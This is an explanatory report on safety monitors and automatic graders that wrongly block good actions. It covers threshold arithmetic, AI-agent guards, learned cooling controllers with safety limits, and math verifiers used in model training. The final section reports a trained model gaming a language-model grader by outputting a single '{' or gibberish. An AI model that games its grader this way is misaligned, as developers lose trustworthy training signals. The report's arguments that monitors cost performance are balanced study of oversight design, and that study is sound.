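# Safety Monitors That Block Better Solutions: False Positives, Lost Performance and How Thresholds Are Tuned

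## When a safety check blocks a good action

A safety monitor checks a proposed action or the state of a system while the system runs, and can warn the operator, block the action or take over. Cooling plants, fighter aircraft, hospital prescribing software, stock exchanges and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software) all use safety monitors. Engineers and regulators add them because nobody can show in advance that a complicated controller, or a tired person, will never do something dangerous. Monitors let some dangerous actions through, and they also stop some actions that would have been safe and correct. A mistaken warning or block is called a false positive.

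A false positive on ordinary work usually wastes a little time. The loss can be much larger when a monitor blocks an action that is better than the usual approach because the people who wrote its rules had never seen anything like it. Many fields measure how often their monitors block routine correct actions, but hardly any measure how often they block better ones. A monitor can rarely block routine correct actions and still stop a large share of improvements.

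### What a monitor does, and where its rules come from

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard engineering design. A primary controller, which may be a person or a program, proposes an input. A separate mechanism checks the input against the system's current state and passes it on unchanged if it is safe. If it is unsafe, the mechanism either switches to a simple backup controller that engineers trust or changes the input only as much as safety requires. This design is attractive because engineers need not verify the primary controller to the same standard, however complicated it becomes.

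Their opening example shows the difference between a warning and a takeover. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned "altitude" and then "pull up", but the unconscious pilot couldn't respond. The collision-avoidance system then took over, rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up.

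A veto is any decision by a monitor to stop or replace an action. A takeover is a veto in which the monitor also supplies the next action, but in most vetoes the software rejects an order and the user has to think of another. A veto is a hard stop if the user cannot dismiss it or needs separate approval to lift it. When a veto is mistaken, the user loses whatever the action would have achieved beyond the fallback, rather than the few seconds of attention and some of the trust lost to a mistaken warning. A wrong intervention can also create a new hazard, and *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) includes this possibility in its measures.

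In *SMOF*, a framework from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, engineers derive a monitor's safety rules from an analysis of hazards. They pick variables that the monitor can observe, set a safety margin ahead of the dangerous value, and specify an intervention for when that margin is crossed. Suppose the hazard is a robot arm striking somebody. The monitor may have no reliable way to detect people, but it can read the arm's speed, so the engineers cap the speed well below the level that would cause injury. The cap is a proxy check, which tests for something correlated with danger instead of the danger itself, so it will also stop a fast movement in an empty room. A monitor's conservatism is the gap between what it forbids and what is actually dangerous.

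Experts rely on experience at every step of designing a safety monitor. They list the hazards they have met or can imagine, choose the variables they are used to watching, and tend to set limits that competent operators already stay within. The LAAS-CNRS researchers recognize that monitors can restrict useful behavior, and use the word "permissiveness" for a monitor's ability to ensure safety without reducing what the system can do. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* proposes specifying the system's desired tasks alongside its hazards, so that engineers can look for rules that leave those tasks possible. This helps with known tasks, but engineers cannot list a better method that nobody has thought of yet.

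Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two strategies for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect, so it flags new behaviour by design. Policy detection flags only what is on a list of undesirable behaviour drawn up in advance. Axelsson warns designers against any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, including activity "perhaps not even known at the time of making the policy". That advice seems hard to follow fully, so policy detection may also flag harmless new behaviour, though it looks less likely to do so than anomaly detection.

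### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An action is either good or dangerous, and the monitor either allows it or blocks it. In an invented example, a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor blocks 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the good ones.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | about 9,890 | about 100 | 9,990 |
| Dangerous actions | 1 | 9 | 10 |

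The false-positive rate is the share of good actions that the monitor flags or blocks, here 1%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, here 10%. The wrong-block share is the share of blocks that fall on good actions, here about 100 out of 109, or 92%. The monitor is right about 99% of good actions, but more than nine in ten of its blocks are wrong because there are 999 good actions for each dangerous one. At that ratio, 1% of the good actions is about 11 times as many as 90% of the dangerous ones.

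Axelsson worked through the same arithmetic for a hypothetical computer network that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate has much less effect. At the stricter false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

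Where users can dismiss warnings, the share they dismiss is called the override rate. It differs from the share of warnings that were wrong, though people often confuse the two. A user may dismiss a correct warning out of fatigue or because the danger is already under control, and may obey a wrong one to avoid an argument. Axelsson expected that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. If so, a high override rate is partly a result of past false positives and a poor measure of current ones.

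Figures from different fields are hard to compare, partly because studies count different units. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a study of a guard for AI agents, counts whole runs, so a harmless run that the guard does not allow is one false positive, however many steps it contained. If a monitor wrongly blocked 1% of single actions, independently of one another, it would interrupt roughly 40% of harmless fifty-action runs, so its false positive rate could be reported as either 1% or 40%. The share of blocks that are wrong is even harder to compare across fields, because it depends on how rare danger is in each.

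Guerin and colleagues argue that results hold only for one monitored model in one setting. They propose measuring consequences instead of counting errors. They define safety gain as the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard as the hazard that remains, and availability cost as the average difference between what the system achieves without the monitor and with it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to vision-based aircraft landing and found that stacking several monitors caught more errors but raised the availability cost with each addition.

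Availability cost is the better measure of lost performance because it gives more weight to a block on a valuable action. However, Guerin and colleagues compute their measures on a test set with known right answers. Such answers exist for spotting pedestrians in photographs, but not for an action that nobody has tried. If experts supply the missing answers, correctness is judged by their usual practice.

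### Blocks on unconventional actions

Even an accurate false-positive rate is an average, and the rate may differ greatly between kinds of action. In a second invented example, 5% of good actions are unconventional. The monitor blocks 20% of those and only 0.5% of the routine ones, so a good unconventional action is forty times as likely to be blocked as a good routine one. Out of 10,000 good actions, the monitor blocks 100 unconventional ones and about 48 routine ones. The overall false-positive rate is just under 1.5%, yet about two thirds of the wrongly blocked actions are unconventional.

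Retuning can make this worse without anyone noticing. If engineers relax the rules that annoy users most and cut the rate for routine actions from 0.5% to 0.1%, the overall rate falls to about 1.1%, but the monitor still blocks all 100 unconventional actions.

Errors do cluster in practice. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for AI agents, traces the largest group of its false positives to harmless uses of sensitive tools. This is an example of a proxy check, but a harmless action isn't necessarily unconventional, let alone better than the usual approach. Some of the 100 blocked actions in the example would have done the job in an odd way without doing it better.

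AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, made a famous strong move in the board game Go that professional practice would have ruled out. It was move 37 in the second of five games against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind's head recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). About a hundred moves later, the stone was where AlphaGo needed it to win. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the move went against all conventional teaching.

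No monitor checked AlphaGo's moves, but a rule that rejected every move with less than, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming from a human player would have blocked move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. The same rule would have blocked Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Google rated equally improbable and which won Lee that game.

The match also gives a reason for caution, because experts watching live could not reliably tell a blunder from a discovery. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, the running log by Hassabis (2016), describes AlphaGo's reply to move 78 as a plain mistake. It describes an early move in the fifth game as one that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. The experts learned which it was because the move stood and the game was played to a result, at no risk to anybody.

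### The threshold for blocking

A monitor that cannot be certain has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given what the monitor can observe. Let H be the harm avoided by blocking a bad action, and B the benefit lost by blocking a good one, measured against whatever happens instead. Blocking gains H with probability p and loses B with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

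p × H > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H).

With H at 1,000 and B at 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, about 1%. Raise B to 100 and it becomes 100/1,100, about 9%.

Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* assigns a utility to each of the four combinations of treated or untreated and sick or healthy. For a safety monitor, blocking an action corresponds to treating a patient, B to what a healthy patient loses by being treated, and H to what a sick patient gains.

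*Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that a decision analysis with a single threshold is equivalent to one with all four utilities. Anybody who sets a threshold therefore decides, knowingly or not, how bad a false positive is relative to a missed danger. For example, a team that blocks actions at a 5% probability of harm is treating one missed danger as nineteen times as bad as one lost good action.

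A monitor with a wrong-block share of 92% can therefore still be worth using. The one in the first invented example makes about eleven wrong blocks for each right one, so it does more good than harm if the average harm avoided by a right block (H) is more than eleven times the average benefit lost to a wrong one (B). It is well worth using at H = 1,000 and B = 10, but slightly worse than no monitor if B rises to 100.

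If a more capable system replaces the operators for whom the experts wrote the rule, its good actions achieve more, so B rises and the threshold rises with it. An unusual proposal from this system is also less likely to be a mistake than the same proposal from an average operator, so p falls. Suppose an unusual action used to carry a 5% chance of harm, with B at 10 and H at 1,000. Blocking it was right because 5% is above the threshold of about 1%. If the new system's chance of harm is 2% and B is 100, blocking is wrong because 2% is below the new threshold of about 9%. A fixed limit set for the earlier operators would still block the action. However, a system that is better at reaching its target may also take risks that its designers left out of the target, which would raise p. H would rise too if the system controls more than its predecessors did.

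Measurements from simulated robots give some support to the idea that stronger systems tolerate fewer false alarms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated what share of good runs a monitor could stop and restart before the restarts wasted more time than the monitor saved. For two strong robot controllers, which failed in 11% to 14% of runs, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%, even with a hypothetical detector that catches every failure immediately. For a deliberately weakened controller, it was about 10%. The only harm was wasted time, so H was small, and these percentages should not be applied to machines that can injure people.

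In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) reach a rule of the same form for AI agents. Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it disrupts. On a household simulation where an agent failed about 89% of the time, a pilot test gave r of about 12% and d of about 56%. This put the threshold at 82%, and interventions helped a little. On a question-answering test, another agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% when the same monitoring model could undo its actions. The model was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but performance fell because the interventions disrupted runs that were going well.

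Rare catastrophes are at the other end of the scale. If B is 100 and H is 1,000,000, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and close to 10,000 wrong blocks would be acceptable for each right one. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes this argument about the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety. When a response does little harm and a missed danger may be fatal, even the best possible regulator produces many false alarms. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety, because it separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. Moving a threshold only trades one error for the other. The argument from catastrophe is weak where H is a guess, as it often is, because a large enough guess will justify blocking almost anything.

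### Finding out what a blocked action would have done

All of these quantities depend on what would have happened if the monitor had not blocked the action, which no one can observe once it is blocked. Ordinary logs record only the result of the action taken. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, fill this gap by replay. They return an AI agent to the same point in a task and run each option from there: carry on, hand over to an expert, or quit. They keep a replay only if it matches the original run step by step.

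Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best response in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, so a high risk score alone was not enough to choose between them. On 300 new tasks, a controller trained on replayed outcomes handed over less often than one that reacted to predicted failure (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

The most direct method is to replay the same situation with and without the monitor, which requires a world that engineers can restore exactly, such as a simulator. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes researchers who do this with driving scenarios and count the interventions that prevented a critical failure and those that were unnecessary. Engineers cannot reset a hospital ward or a stock exchange this way, and a simulator can misjudge the unfamiliar actions whose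 value is in doubt.

Researchers can also test a monitor by letting it run without the power to block. It records each action it would have stopped, the action goes ahead, and the outcome shows whether the alarm was correct. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored their monitors this way, on runs left to finish. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on conventional measures of detection and timing, but none of 15 on whether stopping and restarting at the alarms would have used fewer resources than never intervening.

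The drawback is that dangerous actions also go ahead. Another problem is that once a monitor has been blocking actions for some time, operators stop proposing those they expect it to reject, so those actions never reach the log.

Expert review is cheaper and doesn't require letting a dangerous action go ahead. In *AgentGuard* (2026), for instance, three reviewers independently judged whether a guard's effect on each of 300 coding-agent runs was beneficial, neutral or adverse. Reviewers of a live monitor should sample blocks at random, because complaints only bring them the blocks that someone cared enough to contest. Review works well enough for routine actions, but when an action is unconventional, the reviewers may share the assumptions behind the rule that blocked it. Go professionals shown AlphaGo's move 37 on the day it was played, for example, might well have upheld a veto.

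A randomized trial avoids that problem by measuring outcomes directly. The operators lift a random portion of the blocks, or turn the monitor on for only a random portion of users, and compare results. If a block leads to a retry, the comparison also has to account for the extra attempt, which will sometimes succeed by luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

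In the first invented example, such a trial could lift half of the 109 blocks at random, which would release about fifty good actions and four or five dangerous ones. That is a reasonable experiment for a monitor that guards against wasted computing time. If one of those dangerous actions could kill someone, nobody should run the trial, and the operators must rely on simulation and expert judgement.

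## A cooling controller held back by its operators' limits

Cooling plants are a convenient place to study how much safety limits reduce performance, because engineers can run two controllers on the same equipment and compare their electricity use. Most plants follow fixed rules with wide safety margins, since an overheated server room costs far more than some wasted power. In the 2010s Google and DeepMind began replacing those rules with a controller that learned from data, within limits that the operators and developers chose.

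### Google's data centres

In 2016 the two companies built a system that recommended settings to data-centre operators, who vetted them and carried them out by hand. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticized this figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) says that operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. The next version therefore controlled the cooling directly.

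Every five minutes, this system read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It dropped any action it had low confidence in, checked the rest against a list of safety constraints written by the operators, and sent the best one that passed to the data centre. The local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller broke a constraint anyway, the plant automatically went to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back at any time to the on-site rules, which were the backup controller.

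Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao calculated them by comparing electricity used per unit of cooling with the plants' performance before AI control. They attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes at the plants.

The developers had restricted the system to a narrow operating range for safety, and they acknowledged that this reduced its energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but published no estimate of the lost savings.

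Even within that range, the controller surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, said it learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Structured Cabling News' trade notice *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch at a site in the Midwest, the controller chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive but that, on closer inspection, were right for saving energy in those conditions. If the operators had still been approving each action, as they did in 2016, they might well have rejected those settings.

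### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar controller in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it at a university plant that cools several campus buildings and at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded results which actions earn the most reward. Here, using less energy earned a higher reward.

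The learned controller was compared with a rule-based one from Trane, which supplies building-management systems. Trane's rules, drawn from experience and basic physics, determine when each machine runs and its target temperature or flow. Engineers had tuned these rules while preparing the sites, so they were probably harder to beat than the rules at an average plant.

The two controllers ran each plant on alternate days for three months, in the season between cool and warm weather. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover so that the effects of one controller wouldn't be counted in the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

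The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports the 9% saving at the university and the 13% saving at the commercial complex, and describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Savings were larger in cool weather and at light load, when the machines had spare capacity and the controller had more options. They might therefore be smaller over a full year with a hot summer.

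### From 100,000 candidates to one action

Every five minutes the controller had to choose twelve settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. It worked through four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the action limits, which are rules about the settings themselves. A chiller's temperature target, for instance, had to lie between 40°F and 52°F at one site.
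2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest reading to expect from each sensor that had a limit.
3. The controller discarded every combination that it expected to push a sensor past its limit.
4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed. In 5% of cycles it instead tried a promising combination on which they disagreed, to learn from the result.

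If no combination survived, Trane's rules took over. The building's own management system could also modify an action before it reached the equipment.

The third step includes a safety margin. If μ is the average of the ten predictions for a sensor, σ is their standard deviation and u is the sensor's upper limit, a combination survives only if

μ + σ ≤ u.

In an invented example, the limit is 45°F. The controller allows a familiar combination with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F, because the two add up to 44.7°F. It rejects an unfamiliar one with a lower predicted temperature, 44.0°F, because the standard deviation of 1.2°F brings the total to 45.2°F.

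Networks' predictions tend to differ most for actions unlike those in their training data, so this margin probably blocks unconventional actions more often than routine ones. The occasional experiments in the fourth step can't make up for that, because the controller picks them from the actions that weren't blocked. The caution is still reasonable, since predictions about untried settings are less reliable. Control theorists can prove that some filters are safe, but this one keeps sensor readings within limits only if its predictions are right.

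### Finding limits that were too tight

The controller had to respect 59 action limits and 24 limits on sensor readings. It could always stay within the action limits because it chose the settings itself. The sensor readings also depended on the weather and on the delayed effects of earlier actions, so the researchers accepted occasional small violations of those limits.

The limits were hard to write down. Facility managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance, let alone express them mathematically. One temperature limit used nested minimums and maximums over six quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager. The researchers, Trane and the managers compiled the limits specifically for the learned controller, and they turned out to be too strict many times.

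The researchers discovered some of the excess limits because the controller produced no action at all. Certain limits conflicted, so no combination of settings could satisfy all of them. The researchers worked with Trane to establish which limits the plant needed.

The researchers found the rest by regularly comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of Trane's rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The researchers worked with Trane to relax those limits too. They also corrected some sensor limits that were so tight that both controllers kept violating them.

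Engineers can find false positives with little effort by comparing controllers. The old controller has already taken the blocked action at the same plant, so they can look up what happened, which avoids much of the difficulty of learning what the action would have done.

However, the comparison only exposes limits that are stricter than existing practice. Suppose a water temperature is safe down to 60°F, the old rules never go below 70°F, and the operators set a limit of 68°F. The old controller never crosses that limit, so the comparison doesn't flag it. Yet the limit blocks everything from 60°F to 68°F, including any better setting that nobody has tried. Looking for cycles with no available action can also miss overly strict limits, because a limit that removes the best options but leaves mediocre ones never causes such a cycle. Both methods are therefore much less likely to find a blocked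 improvement than contradictory limits or a blocked action that operators already consider normal.

### Colder condenser water

The clearest unconventional gain in the building trials came from how a plant divides work between its chillers and its cooling towers. Chilled water collects heat from the building. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water, and the cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. Making the condenser water colder increases the towers' work and reduces the chillers' work. The best balance depends on the weather, the cooling load and how many machines are running.

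Trane's rules held the condenser-water temperature target constant. The learned controller varied it and on average set it lower, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. When Luo and colleagues compared moments with similar weather, load and numbers of running chillers, lower targets were associated with lower total power. A monitor that treated high tower power as a sign of waste would have blocked this strategy because it would have missed the savings in the chillers.

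The controller also learned to work around faulty sensors. The limit on the plant's main supply water was 45°F, but the sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so setting that chiller to 45°F produced water at 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned to set it to 47°F, which brought the main supply to 45°F. If the operators had capped the chiller's setting at 45°F as a proxy for the supply limit, they would have blocked a correct action. But the cap would have been useful once a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, because the 47°F setting would then have made the water too warm until the controller adjusted.

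### What the limits cost

Luo and colleagues did not measure how much extra energy the system used because of each limit. They would have had to run the controller with and without the limit for long enough to see both versions in comparable weather, which they judged infeasible in the time they had. If each of the 83 limits needed its own three-month trial, testing them one after another would take more than twenty years.

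A rough estimate would take much less work. The controller already predicted the energy use of every combination it discarded for breaking a sensor limit, so developers could record the best of these in each cycle and the limit it broke. Estimating the effect of the action limits would take extra computation, because the controller removed combinations that broke them before making any predictions. The estimates would be least reliable for unfamiliar settings, where the neural networks had little training data.

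Some of the controller's restrictions weren't on the list of limits. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers also tested each new model against a few dozen relationships that they expected from engineering knowledge and past data, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load. A model's score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to use it. In principle, the tests could lead the researchers to reject a model for having learned something true that the engineers did not expect, but in practice they revealed that early models ignored the settings altogether.

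The old rules had caused that fault by using the same settings so consistently that their records contained little information about alternatives. Although the rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, the team eventually discarded the rules' data and trained only on the controller's. Tight limits can cause the same problem, because a controller collects no data on settings it isn't allowed to try and so can't provide the evidence that would justify relaxing the limits.

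### Learned cooling control since 2025

More recent systems report comparable savings and handle their limits in several ways. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller on the air-cooling units of a working data centre for a total of 2,000 hours. The controller saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit.

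The designers built the temperature limits into the reward. For a sensor reading T and a threshold ρ, the controller's reward falls in proportion to ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)). That term is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. The controller therefore learns to stay some margin below the threshold, and its size depends on how heavily the designers weight temperature against energy. One threshold applies to the aisles from which servers draw cold air. After consulting the site's engineers, the designers added another for the air leaving each cooling unit.

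Designers who use penalties must state how much energy a degree of overheating is worth, whereas setting a blocking threshold leaves that judgement implicit. Luo and colleagues decided against penalties because they found it very hard to get specific values for their buildings.

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test candidate controllers on a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with data from the real plant, and have experts verify them. Their system saved up to 4.09% over conventional control at a real data centre. Engineers can try an unfamiliar strategy on the twin without risk, as long as the twin is accurate in conditions the plant has rarely met. The experts may still reject the strategy, and operators are cautious. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76%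 in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

Fixed limits are also still in use. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating, a safety layer blocked thermostat settings below 17°C for both controllers tested. Because the limit applied equally to both, comparing them can't show how much performance was lost to it.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one for an Australian university's chillers. The learned controller delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, against 8.03 for the rule-based one. It also ran the chillers below their minimum load more often, though only briefly and when demand was very low. The developers intend to correct this. If such short dips don't harm the chillers, enforcing the minimum more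 strictly could lose some of the efficiency gain without protecting the equipment.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, come closest to measuring how much stricter limits reduce energy savings. They used a model and a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to estimate how much energy small changes to its cooling would have saved. With only physical and equipment limits, the estimate was 126.8 megawatt-hours (MWh). After they added filters to satisfy human reviewers, it fell to 13.4 MWh, with changes in only 3.6% of the ten-minute intervals. The filters removed changes that would have taken the plant outside its usual range, changes too small to distinguish from model error, and changes that came too soon after the last one.

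The filters cut the estimated savings by nearly nine tenths, but much of the larger, unfiltered estimate may be model error. Jadhav and Liu count a saving whenever their model's prediction for the changed settings is below the power the plant actually used, so they also count intervals in which the prediction is merely too low. They calculate the plant's total waste in a similar way, adding up the intervals in which it used more power than predicted and ignoring those in which it used less. The model's average error was about 0.02 megawatts, and roughly half of that came from predictions that were too low. Over the 8,300 hours of data, this adds up to about 85 MWh, which matches the 85.2 MWh of waste that they report. The filters may have blocked real savings, apparent savings caused by model error, or both, and replaying old records can't show which.

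## Automatic graders that mark correct solutions wrong

An automatic grader is a program that marks another program's work as right or wrong by fixed rules. Unlike a safety monitor, or the permission checks that stop a coding agent's commands before they run, it acts only after the work is finished. The people who write its rules have certain solutions in mind, and a capable system may produce correct solutions they didn't expect. Researchers can re-examine a rejected answer without time pressure or danger, so they can count a grader's mistakes. The operators of a cooling plant can't count a safety monitor's mistakes the same way.

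Researchers who study graders call the rejection of a correct answer a "false negative", because they count an accepted answer as a positive result. This is the same error as a monitor's false positive. To avoid confusion, the term used below is "wrong rejection".

### Equivalent answers in an unexpected form

AI developers train language models on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based verifier extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the reference answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The programmers who write the matching rules can't foresee every way of writing an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. It also rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference answer used the equivalent standard symbol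 for the number of ways to choose four things from n.

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two answers to each problem from language models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each of the 8,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three popular verifiers on one strong model's answers, and later added a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance. The table gives the share of correct answers that each verifier rejected.

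| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Verl does worst on every dataset because it mostly compares characters, while the other two graders interpret formulas. All three almost never accept a wrong answer.

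*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, 38.5%, but this is the wrong-block share, the share of rejections that were mistaken. A model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and another rule-based verifier rejected 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models re-marked these rejected answers and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses. If nearly all of the roughly one million answers were in the right format, and nearly all of the accepted ones were correct, the verifier rejected about 10% of correct answers.

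The most common causes were ordinary words in an answer, formatting and notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four verifiers on answers rewritten in ways certain to preserve their meaning, and the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such audits, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one verifier's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Most of these answers were therefore rejected for how they were written, and the mathematics behind them may have been conventional.

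Wrong rejections seem to become more common as models improve. Huang and colleagues ran the Hugging Face verifier on answers from four models, and it accepted only 92% of the correct answers from the two strongest, clearly less than for the weaker two. They attribute the gap to the strong models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder to match. If so, the verifier is least reliable on the problems where the stronger models do better. The evidence is thin, though, because the two strong models also reason at much greater length than the others and may format their answers differently.

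The share of rejections that are mistaken would rise with model strength even if the verifier's error rate stayed the same. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones. About 9% of its rejections are mistaken if the model gets half its answers right, and 47% if the model gets 90% right.

### How wrong rejections affect training

Both research teams trained models with a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how its attempts compare. Each attempt gets a score, called its advantage:

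advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts the angle problem eight times, correctly answering π/4 once and 45° once, and gets the other six wrong. A perfect grader would give both correct attempts an advantage of +1.73. A verifier that rejects 45° gives the π/4 attempt +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so training discourages the correct 45° attempt as strongly as the wrong ones. If 45° had been the only correct attempt, all eight rewards would be 0, so every advantage would also be 0 and the model would learn nothing from having solved the problem.

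In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, the automatic verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of attempts on average. Early in training, it found no correct attempt for about half of the problems, while the language models that re-marked the attempts found none for only 35%. The researchers had selected hard problems, so the losses would probably be smaller on easier ones.

To measure how these wrong rejections affect training, Huang and colleagues trained the same model twice on one mathematics dataset. Its average score on six tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rule-based Hugging Face verifier alone, and to 57.3% when a small language model re-marked every answer that the verifier had rejected. The verifier alone therefore produced about 86% of the larger gain. On the general dataset, where it rejected 53% of correct answers, the score on a science test rose from 36.4% to 41.4% with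 the verifier alone and to 45.0% with re-marking, so the verifier alone produced only 58% of the larger gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also used a small language model, TinyV, to re-mark rejected answers. This raised the trained model's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on problems whose answers are hard to verify, but by only one point on a standard mathematics test. Its score on a third test fell slightly. Another language model graded the hard-to-verify problems, so some of the ten-point gain might come from both models accepting the same wrong answers.

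*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that training tolerates some grader error, though its results do not show that wrong rejections are harmless. Training may tolerate these errors partly because a model can learn to write answers in the form the grader accepts. That helps with equivalent forms such as 45° and π/4, where switching between them loses nothing. It would not help if the grader rejected a better method, because the model would learn to abandon that method.

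### Graders that accept too much

Using a language model as the grader reduces wrong rejections, but the model being trained can learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model for grading, and it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%, but using it in training gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same answers fell. The model had learned that the grader would accept a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. On the general dataset, the model ended at 35.9% on the science test, slightly below its starting score.

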